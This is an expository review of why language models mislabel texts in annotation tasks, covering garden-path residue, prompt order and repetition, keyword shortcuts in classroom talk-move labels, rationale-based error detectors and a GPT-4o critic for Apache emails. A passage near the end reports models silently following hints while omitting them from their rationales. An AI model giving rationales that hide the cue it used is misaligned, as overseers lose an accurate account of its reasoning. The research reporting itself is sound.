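The phrase "this use" refers to the practice described in the previous sentence. The paper cited between the two sentences is only a source on that practice. A reader who thinks the objection is to the paper will conclude that the passage accuses Lupton and Mather of making inequality worse, and "criticism" is the right label for that reading. The passage actually cites their paper to support its complaint about mapping. The category definition is the same under both readings, so the wrong label comes only from misreading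 "this use".

Nishikawa and Koshiba interpret the error that way, but they couldn't observe the misreading because the prompt they print asked only for the label. The negative words in the passage may instead have led the model to answer "criticism" without linking them to anything. Asking the model in a fresh prompt what makes inequalities worse would help distinguish these explanations.

The model also rarely mislabelled other citations as criticism. With the prompt that gave the most consistent answers, it used the criticism label three times, always for background citations, and missed all 12 real criticisms. Its overall accuracy was 62%, below the 71% it would have achieved by labelling every citation as background.

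### Remedies aimed at reference

One remedy is to ask for every possible referent before asking for a label. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, tried this on two small models, using sentences in which an engineer attached an engine to a boxcar and "sent it" somewhere. Qwen2.5 7B recognised half the time that "it" could mean either object, while Aya Expanse 8B consistently named only one. When the researchers asked directly whether "it" was ambiguous, both models answered yes every time. They correctly answered no for 97.7% of unambiguous sentences, but those sentences were easy, such as one about a chef preparing a dish and serving it.

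Giving a language model possible referents for a pronoun can lead it to misread the pronoun. Dang and colleagues asked whether "it" could mean the whole object, such as a car. The language model Aya answered yes about as often when a worker had taken the parts apart as when the worker had joined them.

Hartmann recommends assessing ambiguity in one step and classifying in another, but did not test this. A separate check would let a project send doubtful texts to a human reviewer, though false alarms could add many clear texts to the reviewer's workload. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 posts are ambiguous, and that GPT-4o performs as it did with the "Answer 'Ambiguous'" prompt. It would flag about 42 of the 50, and fail to name the right person in about 550 of the 950 clear posts. If it marked all of those 550 as ambiguous, only about 7% of the flagged posts would actually be ambiguous.

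An "unclear" label has the same problem. Nishikawa and Koshiba added a "pending" option to a task in which GPT-3.5 labelled citations as positive, neutral or negative. The model used it for 30 of the 181 citations, and 24 of those were neutral, the category it had previously handled best. It labelled 64% of the remaining citations correctly, compared with 70% of all citations under an earlier prompt without the option. The wording of the prompts may explain some of the difference.

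Replacing pronouns with names removes the ambiguity from the text, but no one has measured how this affects label accuracy. If the same model does the rewriting, it may write its misreading into the post, so the labelling prompt should also include the original. Rewriting by hand is more useful as a test. A researcher can replace "She was suspended" with "My sister was suspended" in a sample of posts and count how many labels change.

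Giving models more context has had mixed results. Hartmann gave GPT-5 links to the Reddit threads, and on the comments that needed them, both runs with links did worse than the run without. In one of the runs with links, GPT-5 opened the threads for 106 comments, only 28 of which needed it. Its accuracy was 84% when it opened a thread and 94% when it didn't, but this comparison is unreliable because GPT-5 may have opened threads for the harder comments. Across the main dataset, it scored 90.7% without context, 89.7% with links and 93.1% when told to request context if it needed any. In the sister's case, the post already contains the deciding sentence, which helps only if the model gives up its first reading when it reaches that sentence.

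## First readings that persist after later words rule them out

The post about the suspended sister makes clear who "she" is only near the end, when it adds that she is still at home without pay. By then the model has already processed "She was suspended". Researchers can test what happens to a first reading like this with garden-path sentences, which suggest one interpretation and then rule it out. In open language models, the first reading continues to influence later text even after the model has detected the conflict.

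### Garden-path sentences

In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first take "the deer" as the object of "hunted". But "ran" needs a subject, and only "the deer" can be it, so the sentence doesn't say what the man hunted. A comma after "hunted" would prevent the misreading. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, explain that people slow down most at the word that rules out the first reading and at the words just after it. Many theories attribute this to reanalysis, in which the reader replaces one sentence structure with another.

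The conflict also affects language models' predictions. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, cite an estimate for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In one type of garden-path sentence, its surprisal at the deciding words was about 4 bits higher than in an unambiguous version, which means it gave those words roughly a sixteenth of the probability they had in the unambiguous version. Even so, people's reading slows much more than models' surprisal predicts.

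Registering the conflict doesn't guarantee a correct final reading. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and models questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" People saw each sentence one word at a time and gave the expected answer, "no", to 37% of these questions. The best model, o1-preview, averaged 78%.

These scores overstate the misreading because, as the researchers acknowledge, the accurate answer is "not necessarily". The man may well have been hunting that deer. Accuracy rose when they replaced the deer with a child, whom a man is unlikely to hunt, and for people this change had a larger effect than the order of the clauses. In a second, more convincing test, the researchers had models split each sentence in two, as in "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Nearly all the models were right more than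 90% of the time when the clauses came in an unambiguous order, and all did worse on the garden-path versions.

The same team later tested 31 models in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025). GPT-5 correctly answered 32% of the questions about sentences like the one with the deer when it used little reasoning, and about 87% with reasoning effort set to high. Reasoning lowered the scores of some smaller models, with Qwen3-8B falling from 28% to about 1%. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that garden paths are hard because a model has to discard an interpretation, whereas the other difficult sentences in the study mostly strain memory.

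### Why a transformer keeps the first reading

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so at every layer a model computes its hidden states for "the deer" from "While the man hunted the deer" alone. That text favours the object reading. The hidden states are identical to those in "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the deer is the object, because the words up to that point are the same.

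The next word, "ran", can attend to everything before it, so its hidden states can reflect the correct structure. But the hidden states of "the deer" don't change, because "the deer" cannot attend to "ran". The software normally stores these states for reuse, and recomputing them would produce the same values.

All later tokens, including the rationale and the label in a labelling task, can attend both to the states at "the deer", which reflect the object reading, and to those at "ran into the woods", which can reflect the correction. The architecture alone doesn't determine which set will have more influence, so researchers have to measure it.

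### Measuring what remains

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, 22 of them in every version of the main experiment. The method comes from research on priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure after meeting it. Each model read a garden-path sentence followed by an unrelated fragment such as "While the nurse washed". Ding then compared the probabilities of two ways to continue:

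L = log P(washed the baby,) − log P(washed, the baby).

A higher L means the model is more likely to treat the baby as the object of "washed". If the abandoned reading of the deer persists, it should raise L.

A simple comparison with the comma version would not isolate that effect, because a missing comma could also lead the model to leave out commas later. The verb matters too, as some verbs make an object more likely. Ding therefore used four versions of each sentence:

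| Sentence before the fragment | Comma | Verb can take an object |
|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | No | Yes |
| While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | No | No |
| While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | Yes | Yes |
| While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | Yes | No |

The measure of the persisting reading, which Ding calls the residue, is

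A = (L_hunted − L_slept, both without a comma) − (L_hunted − L_slept, both with a comma).

The first difference removes the general effect of a missing comma, and the second removes the general effect of the verb. The remaining effect occurs only when the comma is missing and the verb can take an object, which is when the misreading arises.

Across the 22 models, the residue averaged 0.72 nats (natural-log units), which roughly doubles the odds of an object continuation. This was 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really was the object. The residue was positive in all 22 models. It was also positive on a separate set of 48 sentences, although its median there was only 0.36 nats.

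A model might still learn from the first sentence to omit commas specifically after verbs like "hunted". To check this, Ding replaced "the deer" with "they", which cannot be an object, as in "While the man hunted they ran into the woods." Compared with this version, the garden path still had an effect of 0.47 nats, about two-thirds of the original effect. Most of the residue therefore depends on a noun that could have been an object.

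Another control kept the words "hunted the deer" in a sentence where the deer could not be the object: "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods." The median effect was only 12% of the residue, but it was 45% in Llama 3.1 70B and over 50% in two Qwen2.5 7B models. So in some capable models, neighbouring words can produce some of the misreading even when the grammar never allowed it.

The effect also appears in text that models write freely. Ding sampled continuations from 12 models and found that the residue increased the share of continuations with an object by an average of 5 percentage points. That is a modest change in behaviour, given how much the odds changed.

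### Replacing the states of "the deer"

Ding used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal states with states from a different input and measures how the output changes, to find out where later text gets the old reading. Ding ran the model on the comma version, where "the deer" is already a subject, and copied the states for those two words into the garden-path run at every layer, leaving the sentence's words unchanged. If the old reading comes from "the deer", this replacement should remove it.

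Only about 1% of the residue remained in Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, though the margin of error extends to just over 20%. The pooled estimate across all nine models in this experiment was 37%, with a range of 1% to 71%. Replacing the states of "ran into the woods" instead left the residue unchanged on average, but almost doubled it in the two largest models.

Any replacement might disrupt a model, so Ding also copied in states for "the deer" from another context where it was read as the object. In seven models, 70% to 111% of the residue remained. The patching results are therefore good causal evidence that later text depends on the original reading of the noun, especially in the largest models tested.

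The model's states for "ran into the woods" have an opposing effect. After a garden-path sentence, models also adapt to the corrected structure, and they adapt more when the deciding word has higher surprisal. This adaptation mainly affects the surprisal of "cried" in a later sentence such as "While the nurse washed the baby cried." The effects of the old reading and the adaptation on that surprisal nearly cancel out, leaving an average net effect of 0.05 nats.

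The adaptation can also hide the old reading in sampled text. After a garden path, up to 29% of a model's continuations were also garden-path sentences without a comma, compared with at most 2.4% after the comma version. When the two versions were compared directly in Llama 3.1 70B, object continuations were 17.6 percentage points less frequent after the garden path. But with the full set of controls, and only then, the 5-point increase appears.

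### Corrected statements

A mistaken claim can also affect a model's predictions after an explicit correction. Ding gave nine models short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday. To confirm, the meeting is on" and compared the probabilities they gave to the two days as the next word. In a control version, the first sentence was "The *dinner* is on Thursday", so the text still contained "Thursday" but not the mistaken claim.

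In eight of the nine models, the corrected claim raised the odds of "Thursday" relative to "Monday", by factors ranging from just under two to nearly ten. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, it lowered them. These figures measure a change from the control, so a model may still have given "Monday" a much higher probability. Ding's discussion describes the eight models as still preferring the old value, but this measure doesn't show that.

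How the old statement influenced the answer also varied by model. In most models, blocking the final answer's attention to the old statement didn't reduce that influence, but blocking every later token's attention to it did. This means the old value had reached the answer through the tokens in between, including the correction. In Llama 3.1 70B and two Qwen2.5 models, the old statement influenced the answer directly.

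Ding concludes that adding a correction works less well than removing the mistaken text. This could matter when a model writes in its rationale that the company suspended the manager and then corrects the mistake. But the experiment used templated statements placed in the input, and a model may respond differently to text it generated itself. As a precaution, researchers could delete the mistaken sentence and regenerate the rest of the rationale.

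### The race-conditions hypothesis

A model can also misread a word when the deciding clue comes first. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) gives the example of a man who walks to the bank because he is going fishing. If a user then asks whether he can use a cash machine there, a model may answer "yes" because it takes "bank" to mean a financial institution. In a similar conversation in September 2024, Google's Gemini treated the bank as a riverbank in one reply and as a financial institution in the next.

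The proposed explanation depends on the order of a model's layers. At each layer, a token can use only what the previous layer computed for other tokens. The states of "bank" need information from "fishing" before they can represent a riverbank, and the question's tokens need information from "bank" before the model can answer. If the question's tokens get that information at layer 10, but "bank" isn't represented as a riverbank until layer 15, the right meaning arrives too late. Programmers call this a race condition, where two processes run in parallel and the result is wrong if they finish in the wrong order.

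Lepori and colleagues tested this mainly on Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts contained a clue, such as "I am holding a fishing rod", and a word such as "bank", followed by a yes-or-no question about the word's meaning. Other prompts renamed capital cities or indicated the gender of someone in a given profession. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added up to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. The states of words like "bank" also took more layers to reflect the right meaning.

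The researchers then blocked attention to the clue in a few layers at a time. Blocking it in the first half of the network reduced accuracy, but blocking it in the second half had almost no effect. The eventual answer also became detectable at around layer 20, near the middle. These results suggest that the meaning of "bank" can affect the answer only within a limited range of layers.

Next, the researchers copied the states of the ambiguous word from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the settled meaning was available sooner. Accuracy increased, and by a similar amount when they prevented further processing of the copied states, which supports the idea that timing matters, not just extra computation. Random changes to the states helped much less. However, the researchers tried many pairs of layers for every question and counted a success if any pair worked. No single pair produced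 the full improvement of more than 30 percentage points, which required choosing a working pair for each question in hindsight.

Lepori and colleagues propose giving new models recurrent connections, which would let the later layers at one token feed the earlier layers at the next. For existing models, they propose a more advanced form of the copying method. The current form is impractical because the user has to know in advance which word to fix and which layers to use.

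The two accounts apply to different texts. In the deer sentence, the clue comes after the ambiguous noun, so the model can't use it at any layer when processing "the deer". In the bank example, the clue comes first, but the model may use it too late. The sister's post is like the deer sentence, because "She was suspended" comes before the sentence that shows who lost her pay.

### Testing prompts for labelling

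These experiments concern misreadings of the input, before the model has written anything. They support the possibility that a rationale draws on a reading that the rest of the post rules out, but they don't show how often this produces a wrong label. Ding measured changes in later text, which were not a good guide to comprehension. Among ten models that could answer simple control questions, the sentences with the largest changes were not the ones that most often led to a "yes" when Ding asked whether the man had hunted the deer. Lepori and colleagues did find wrong answers, but with prompts designed to provoke them.

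The results suggest two changes to test. One is to put the question before the text, so that the model can use the question as it processes each word. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When a request to find the fruit came before a list, the model marked in each item's hidden states whether it was a match. When the researchers moved the mark to another item, the model chose that item. When the request came after the list, the marks had little influence.

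A question that appears only at the start of a prompt can lose influence by the end. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, found this in models that answer questions about images. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27% on one demanding test when the question came before the image and 35% when it came after. Putting the question first changed how the model processed the image, but the answer drew too little on the distant question. Asking the question both before and after the image recovered most of the difference in score.

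A related problem occurs with text when the question and options come before the passage. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 small open models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69% with the passage first and 55% with the question and options first, which was close to the score with no passage. When the options come first, the options' hidden states cannot include anything from the passage, so the model has to compare the two in a single step at the end. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8 points, and step-by-step reasoning roughly halved the gap between the two orders. A labelling prompt that lists its categories before the post has the same order as the weaker format, so repeating the categories after the post may help.

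The other change is to repeat the text. In a second copy of the deer sentence, "the deer" can attend to "ran" in the first copy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeated entire prompts for seven commercial and open models. Without reasoning, accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and never fell significantly, although their threshold for significance was lenient. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help. With step-by-step reasoning, there were 5 improvements, 1 decline and 22 ties, perhaps because models often restate the question when they reason.

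The closest evidence from labelling concerns individual words, such as those that name a person or describe an event. Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, trained seven open models on texts repeated several times. On average, each model scored 0.1 to 3.1 F1 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than versions of it modified to let tokens attend to later words directly. Repeating text in an ordinary prompt may not produce the same gain, because these models were trained on repeated text.

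Repetition also leaves the first copy in place, and Ding's results suggest that later text could still draw on it. None of these studies tried repetition on garden-path sentences. A labelling project could test it on posts with known labels, grouped by whether the deciding clue comes before or after the ambiguous word. The model would label each post from a prompt that contains it once and from a prompt that contains it twice, with the same codebook. If the errors occur because the model can't revise earlier states, repetition should help most when the clue comes after the ambiguous word. Similar gains in both groups would point to another cause.

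## Keywords that trigger the wrong label in classroom transcripts

A single word can lead a model to the wrong label even in an unambiguous sentence. Teachers often use "why" to ask for an explanation, but they also use it for other purposes. Researchers have compared thousands of labels for classroom talk with the rationales that models wrote for them. The wording of a rationale helps to predict whether its label is right, but this doesn't show that the wording caused the label.

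### Six talk moves

Talk moves are things teachers say to get students to share and build on ideas. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026) cites research linking them to student outcomes, and coaches often work on them with teachers. Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025), in *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, had six models label 10,522 teacher utterances from mathematics lessons. Trained experts had already labelled the same utterances, using a manual with six moves:

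| Move | What the teacher does | Example from the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Everyone Together | Gets students to listen and pay attention to each other | "What did she say?" |
| Getting Students to Relate to Another's Ideas | Asks students to react to a classmate's comment | "Do you agree or disagree with him?" |
| Restating | Repeats a student's words exactly | "Exponent." |
| Revoicing | Repeats a student's idea with added or changed words | "So instead of one flat edge, it had two." |
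| Pressing for Accuracy | Asks for a mathematical answer or term | "What is 6 times 6?" |
| Pressing for Reasoning | Asks students to explain, give evidence, share their thinking or connect ideas | "Can you explain why?" |

The models could also leave an utterance unlabelled. Their agreement with the experts ranged from 0.38 to 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

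### Questions that begin with "Why"

In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) warn that models rely too much on keywords. Their example is a model that labels any question starting with "Why" as Pressing for Reasoning. They cite Vanacore and Kizilcec for this, but that earlier paper reports a high false positive rate and doesn't discuss "Why" questions. Neither paper counts how often the error occurs.

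The earlier results are consistent with keywords triggering the wrong label. When the prompt contained definitions but no examples, the six models found 93% to 98% of the real cases of Pressing for Reasoning, but only 15% to 20% of the utterances they gave that label were real cases. For every 100 real cases, GPT-5 would find 97 and wrongly apply the label to about 470 other utterances.

The manual includes a question that could cause this error: "Why did your classmates think that it was 7/2?" It belongs under Getting Students to Relate to Another's Ideas, because the teacher is asking about other students' thinking. A rationale could start with the accurate statement that the teacher asks students to explain why. If it then left out the classmates, Pressing for Reasoning would seem the obvious label.

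The definitions may also be at fault. The manual lists "How did you solve it?" under Pressing for Accuracy, but a careful reader who had only the one-sentence definitions might well choose Pressing for Reasoning. Adding all the manual's examples to the prompt, including this one, raised the share of correct Pressing for Reasoning labels to only 17–27%.

In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) recommend checking whether the written rule clearly supports the expert's label before blaming the model. They describe a codebook for statements about European summits. The original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The talk-moves experts agreed very closely, with a kappa above 0.90, but they too may have learned conventions that the short definitions leave out.

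Changing the keyword would help separate these explanations. A researcher could replace "Why did you add 3?" with "What made you add 3?", which has the same purpose, and see whether the label changes. The reverse test would use the keyword in a question that doesn't request reasoning, such as "Why don't you read the problem out loud?" If the model labeled that question Pressing for Reasoning but didn't give that label to "Can you read the problem out loud?", the keyword would be the likely cause. Neither study ran such a test.

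### A detector that reads only the rationale

Ahtisham and colleagues looked for a way to find wrong labels without knowing their cause. They gave the same transcripts to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and asked each model for a short rationale whenever it assigned a move. This produced 30,300 labels with rationales, up to four per utterance. Because the models explained only the moves they assigned, the data can reveal wrongly assigned moves but not missed ones.

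The researchers marked each label as right or wrong by comparing it with the experts' label. They then converted each rationale into a list of word weights, using a method called TF-IDF. In its basic form, the weight of a word w in a rationale d is

weight(w, d) = (number of times w occurs in d) × log(N / n_w),

where N is the number of rationales and n_w is the number that contain w. A word that appeared in every rationale, as "teacher" nearly might, would have a weight of zero. A word found in one rationale in 100 would have a weight of about 4.6 each time it occurred. The method ignores word order and, apart from a few thousand word weights, the detector had no information about the utterance or the lesson.

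The best detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of checks to the weights, such as whether "verbatim" is present, and then predicts whether the label is right. The researchers trained the forest on 24,190 rationales and tested it on the other 6,110. It was correct 81.1% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.83. Four other standard methods scored 0.79 to 0.81.

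The F1 score measures how well the detector identifies *correct* labels. The published figures imply that about 54% of the test labels were correct, so a rule that accepted every label would score about 0.70. They also imply that the forest flagged about 76% of the wrong labels and 15% of the right ones. Of the labels it accepted, 81% were right. The forest would be useful for choosing which labels a person should check first, and it costs much less than having a second model review every rationale.

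### Results by model and talk move

The random forest's F1 score was above 0.85 on labels from GPT-5 and o3, but only 0.75 on those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that Claude's faulty rationales more closely resemble its sound ones. The difference may also reflect how often each model was right, since F1 tends to be lower when fewer labels are correct. In the earlier study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the lowest average precision of the six models when the prompt contained no examples.

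The researchers also trained a separate detector for each talk move. Their paper gives scores for four of them, which the table compares with a rule that accepts every label. The scores for that rule are estimates, based on how often the same four models were right in the earlier study:

| Move | Labels right in the earlier study | Estimated F1 if every label is accepted | F1 of the separate detector |
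|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing for Accuracy | 58–65% | 0.73–0.79 | 0.86 |
| Restating | 42–63% | 0.59–0.77 | 0.78 |
| Pressing for Reasoning | 15–17% | 0.26–0.29 | 0.48 |
| Getting Students to Relate to Another's Ideas | 49–58% | 0.66–0.73 | 0.46 |

The score of 0.48 for Pressing for Reasoning is a clear improvement on a very low starting point. The result for Getting Students to Relate looks much worse. Ahtisham and colleagues emphasise that the separate detector tripled the general detector's score of 0.15, but accepting every label might have done better than either detector. This comparison is approximate because the later prompt also asked for rationales, which may have changed how often the labels were right.

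The table also suggests that the general detector could do fairly well without finding any fault in a rationale's argument. A rationale usually reveals which label it supports, and some labels are wrong far more often than others, so the detector could recognise rationales for Pressing for Reasoning and reject them. Comparing it with a detector that sees only the label would show how much the rationale adds, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

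### Hedging, thinking and causal words

In a separate analysis, the researchers counted types of words using LIWC, a standard dictionary. Faulty rationales contained about five times as many hedging words, such as "might" and "could", and twice as many words such as "think" and "realize". Correct rationales contained more causal words, such as "because" and "therefore". Contrast words, such as "but" and "however", were about equally common in both. Correct rationales were also shorter for most moves. The exception was Getting Students to Relate, where a good explanation has to mention the teacher and at least two students.

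The difference in causal words is too small to help judge a single rationale. Correct rationales had 0.18 causal words per 100 words, and faulty ones had 0.12. If a rationale is about 20 words long, that is one causal word in every 28 correct rationales and one in every 42 faulty ones.

The example Ahtisham and colleagues give doesn't support their interpretation of hedging as a sign that the model was unsure of its label. In a rationale for a wrong label, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the teacher was clarifying "that the measurement might not be the whole volume because the object is floating." Here "might" describes the measurement in the lesson, not the model's confidence in the label. The sentence also contains "because", which is supposed to mark correct rationales. The correct rationale they print beside it contains the phrase "explicitly asks the student to provide the reasoning ('why')",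 so a rationale that mentions the keyword can be right.

"Thinking" is open to the same objection. One faulty rationale for Pressing for Reasoning describes a teacher "eliciting explanation of their thinking", meaning the students' thinking. The words most predictive of an error for this move were "share", "thinking" and "thoughts", and the move's definition in the earlier study's prompt includes the phrase "share their thinking". Faulty rationales may therefore be repeating the definition, while correct ones cite something the teacher said. This was also the label that models most often got wrong, so its vocabulary could raise the overall count of "think" words in faulty rationales even if those words were no more common in the move's faulty rationales than in its correct ones.

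Hedging is a weak guide to errors in other tasks too. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of question answering, models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging separated right from wrong answers with a score of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. When a question left out what it referred to, the models stated an assumption or said that information was missing in under 6% of the answers they attempted.

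The hedges that models write can be informative. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Qwen model's statements were right 80% of the time when it expressed confidence and 28% of the time when it wrote something like "not sure" or "possibly". But 67% of its answers contained no such wording, and those were right 59% of the time. A labelling project that checked only hedged rationales would miss many errors. Token probabilities offer another signal, which doesn't require the model to express uncertainty in its answer.

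### Whether the rationale caused the label

The talk-moves study can't show that an early misreading led to a wrong label. Ahtisham and colleagues describe the rationales as short justifications of labels the models had already produced, so the rationales could not have changed those labels. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reason in hidden text before they answer, and a misreading there could have affected both the label and the rationale, but the researchers analysed only the rationales.

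A detector can use a model's rationale to identify wrong labels even if the rationale's wording doesn't cause the error. If the word "Why" leads a model to choose Pressing for Reasoning for an utterance that doesn't fit the label, the model then has to justify the wrong label. Its rationale may be long or vague as a result, and the detector can learn to recognise this. Editing the rationale to sound more confident would make the label look more reliable without making it more accurate.

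The split between training and test data could also have been a problem. Four models labelled each utterance, so a random split could put o3's rationale in the training data and GPT-5's rationale for the same utterance in the test data. The detector might then recognise the utterance from an unusual word such as "floating". The February 2026 preprint by Ahtisham and colleagues describes a random split and doesn't address this. The June conference version reports the same results and adds that the researchers kept each transcript entirely in either the training or the test data.

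The sizes of the two parts support that account. An ordinary 80/20 split of 30,300 rationales would put 6,060 in the test data, but it contained 6,110. We would expect a small deviation like this if whole transcripts had to stay together. The preprint gives the same sizes, so it probably used the same split but didn't mention that transcripts were kept together.

The researchers didn't test whether the detector works on a talk move it has never seen. The general detector's score of 0.15 on Getting Students to Relate is discouraging, because its training data included that move. The useful words also vary by move. "Explain" was a good sign for Pressing for Reasoning when followed by "why", but a bad sign for Keeping Everyone Together. A direct test would train the detector on five moves and test it on the sixth. Until someone does that, a project with a new codebook will probably need its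 own expert labels to train a detector. It could use the same labels to train an ordinary classifier on the utterances themselves, but the researchers didn't compare the two approaches.

### Keyword shortcuts in other labelling tasks

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the clearest causal evidence for keyword shortcuts. The researchers inserted "honestly" into Yelp reviews, more often in those with higher ratings, and trained the small model BERT to predict the ratings. Its accuracy was 63% on new reviews with the same pattern and 36% when the researchers reversed the pattern. In a similar test with emotion labels, accuracy fell from 91% to 20%. Larger Llama models were not reliably more resistant. These models learned the shortcut from training data built to contain it, whereas a model that follows a prompt uses associations from its general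 training.

In hate-speech labelling, the keyword is often a slur, which members of a group sometimes reclaim by using it among themselves in a friendly way. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models that each scored above 0.95 on HateCheck, a standard set of test cases. The models wrongly flagged harmless text about some groups more than others. Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the group named in the text, and they traced the difference to reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes for only some groups. A high overall score can hide errors that depend on particular words.

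Older classifiers make the same mistake. *SLAyiNG* (2025) ran two of them on examples of queer slang that annotators had judged harmless. One flagged 8% as toxic and the other 31%, and the examples with reclaimed slurs received the highest toxicity scores.

If models depend on obvious words, they should also miss hate speech that contains none. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) tested models on Bengali social media posts. On average, the models missed 37 of the 46 posts that people had labelled hateful and 26 of the 35 labelled sarcastic. The researchers think this happened because the models failed to recognise meaning that is implicit or depends on context. But the models also tended to choose default labels such as "No" and "Neutral" on other tasks, so missing keywords may explain only some of the errors.

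Rationales are of limited use in finding such shortcuts. Some labelling prompts don't allow them, including one in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) that asks for a post's stance and permits only the word FAVOR or AGAINST. Even when a model gives a rationale, it may leave out the cue it used. Marioriyad, Adim and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, placed hints to the answer in mathematics and logic prompts. Models often mentioned a hint written as an equation, but they often followed a plain hint without acknowledging it. A model that bases its label on the word "Why" could likewise write a rationale about the student's reasoning without mentioning that word, so changing the word in the utterance is a better test than reading the rationale.

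## A misapplied category definition in Apache project emails

A model can understand every sentence of a text and still mislabel it by misapplying the category's definition. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, found this error in GPT-4o's labels for emails about software projects. The model often applied labels to cases that the written definitions excluded. A second call to the same model caught most of these mistakes. The researchers didn't vary the early text of any output, so their study shows how often a misread definition came with a wrong label, but not whether the early text caused the label.

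### Six codes and 3,149 emails

The Apache Software Foundation oversees open-source software projects. New projects go through a mentored probationary period, after which senior members discuss by email whether each one is ready to graduate. Dunivin and colleagues used 16 interviews with members to draw up six codes (labels) for the reasons people give in these discussions. Each code had its own prompt, so labelling 3,149 emails took 18,894 calls to GPT-4o. Each call returned a yes-or-no label and a brief rationale. Dunivin and colleagues don't say which came first, so the rationales may have come too late to influence the labels.

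In testing, GPT-4o's labels agreed fairly well with those that two experts had given to 120 emails. One of the researchers then audited 60 emails per code from among those that GPT-4o had labelled positive:

| Code | F1 in testing | False labels in the audit | Misinterpretation | Debate about the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Vitality | 0.83 | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| Corporate Involvement | 1.00 | 8% | 2% | 7% |
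| Cultural Alignment | 0.74 | 27% | 20% | 12% |
| Mentor Engagement | 0.83 | 53% | 52% | 7% |
| Policy Compliance | 0.77 | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| Technical and Market | 0.80 | 47% | 45% | 3% |

Some labels involved both kinds of error, so the last two columns can add up to more than the total.

The test was too small to reveal the problem with rare codes. The published rates imply that GPT-4o labelled nine of the 120 test emails as Mentor Engagement and got seven right. That is 78%, but with so few emails the true figure could easily have been as low as 40%, and in the audit it was 47%. The perfect score for Corporate Involvement is based on about six emails.

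### Mentioning a mentor and debating a rule

One of the two kinds of error the audit found is misinterpretation, in which the model applies a code to an email that doesn't meet the code's definition. Mentor Engagement, for example, covers the impact and involvement of a project's mentors, such as how active they are and how well they guide the project. The definition excludes emails that mention a mentor's opinion without describing the quality of the mentoring. Suppose an email reads, "As one of the project's mentors, I vote yes." It gives a mentor's opinion but doesn't say whether the mentors did a good job, so the code doesn't apply. If the model's rationale began by noting a mentor's involvement in the vote, the code would seem to fit.

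The Technical and Market category has a similar exclusion. An email that only describes what the software is for doesn't count as a comment on its technical relevance. The writer has to say that the software does its job well or badly.

The other error is to mistake debate about a criterion, which Dunivin and colleagues call meta-discussion, for use of the criterion. For example, "The project's releases break our licensing rules" cites a policy violation as a reason to hold a project back, while "I don't think our rules require three releases" concerns what the policy says and leaves open whether the project complies. Both sentences contain the vocabulary of Policy Compliance, the code for which this error was most common.

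### How the second call works

The remedy is a critic, a separate call to GPT-4o that reviews each positive label. About 15% of the labels were positive, so this cost far less than labelling everything twice. The critic works as follows:

1. It receives the code's definition, the email and the original rationale, and is told to act as an expert reviewer of another AI's decision.
2. It checks whether the rationale relies on a debate about a criterion or on something the definition doesn't cover. The prompt draws particular attention to exclusions.
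3. It checks whether any valid reason for the label remains.
4. It writes a brief analysis, then confirms or vetoes the label and names the type of error.

The third step applies the researchers' sufficiency rule. One good reason is enough to justify a label, so the critic should veto the label only if every reason fails. For example, a rationale might cite both a mentor's vote and a remark that the mentors answered every question within a day. The label should stand because the remark is a valid reason, even though the vote is not.

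GPT-4o had trouble following this rule. When the prompt stated it only once, the model tended to report an error whenever any part of the rationale was wrong. The researchers therefore repeated the rule under a heading that called it critically important, but the model still sometimes broke it. They also dropped an earlier prompt structured as a rigid decision tree, which seemed to distract the model from the overall question.

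Another clause prevents the critic from requiring evidence. An author's statement that a project's members "understand the Apache Way" is enough for Cultural Alignment, even without an example.

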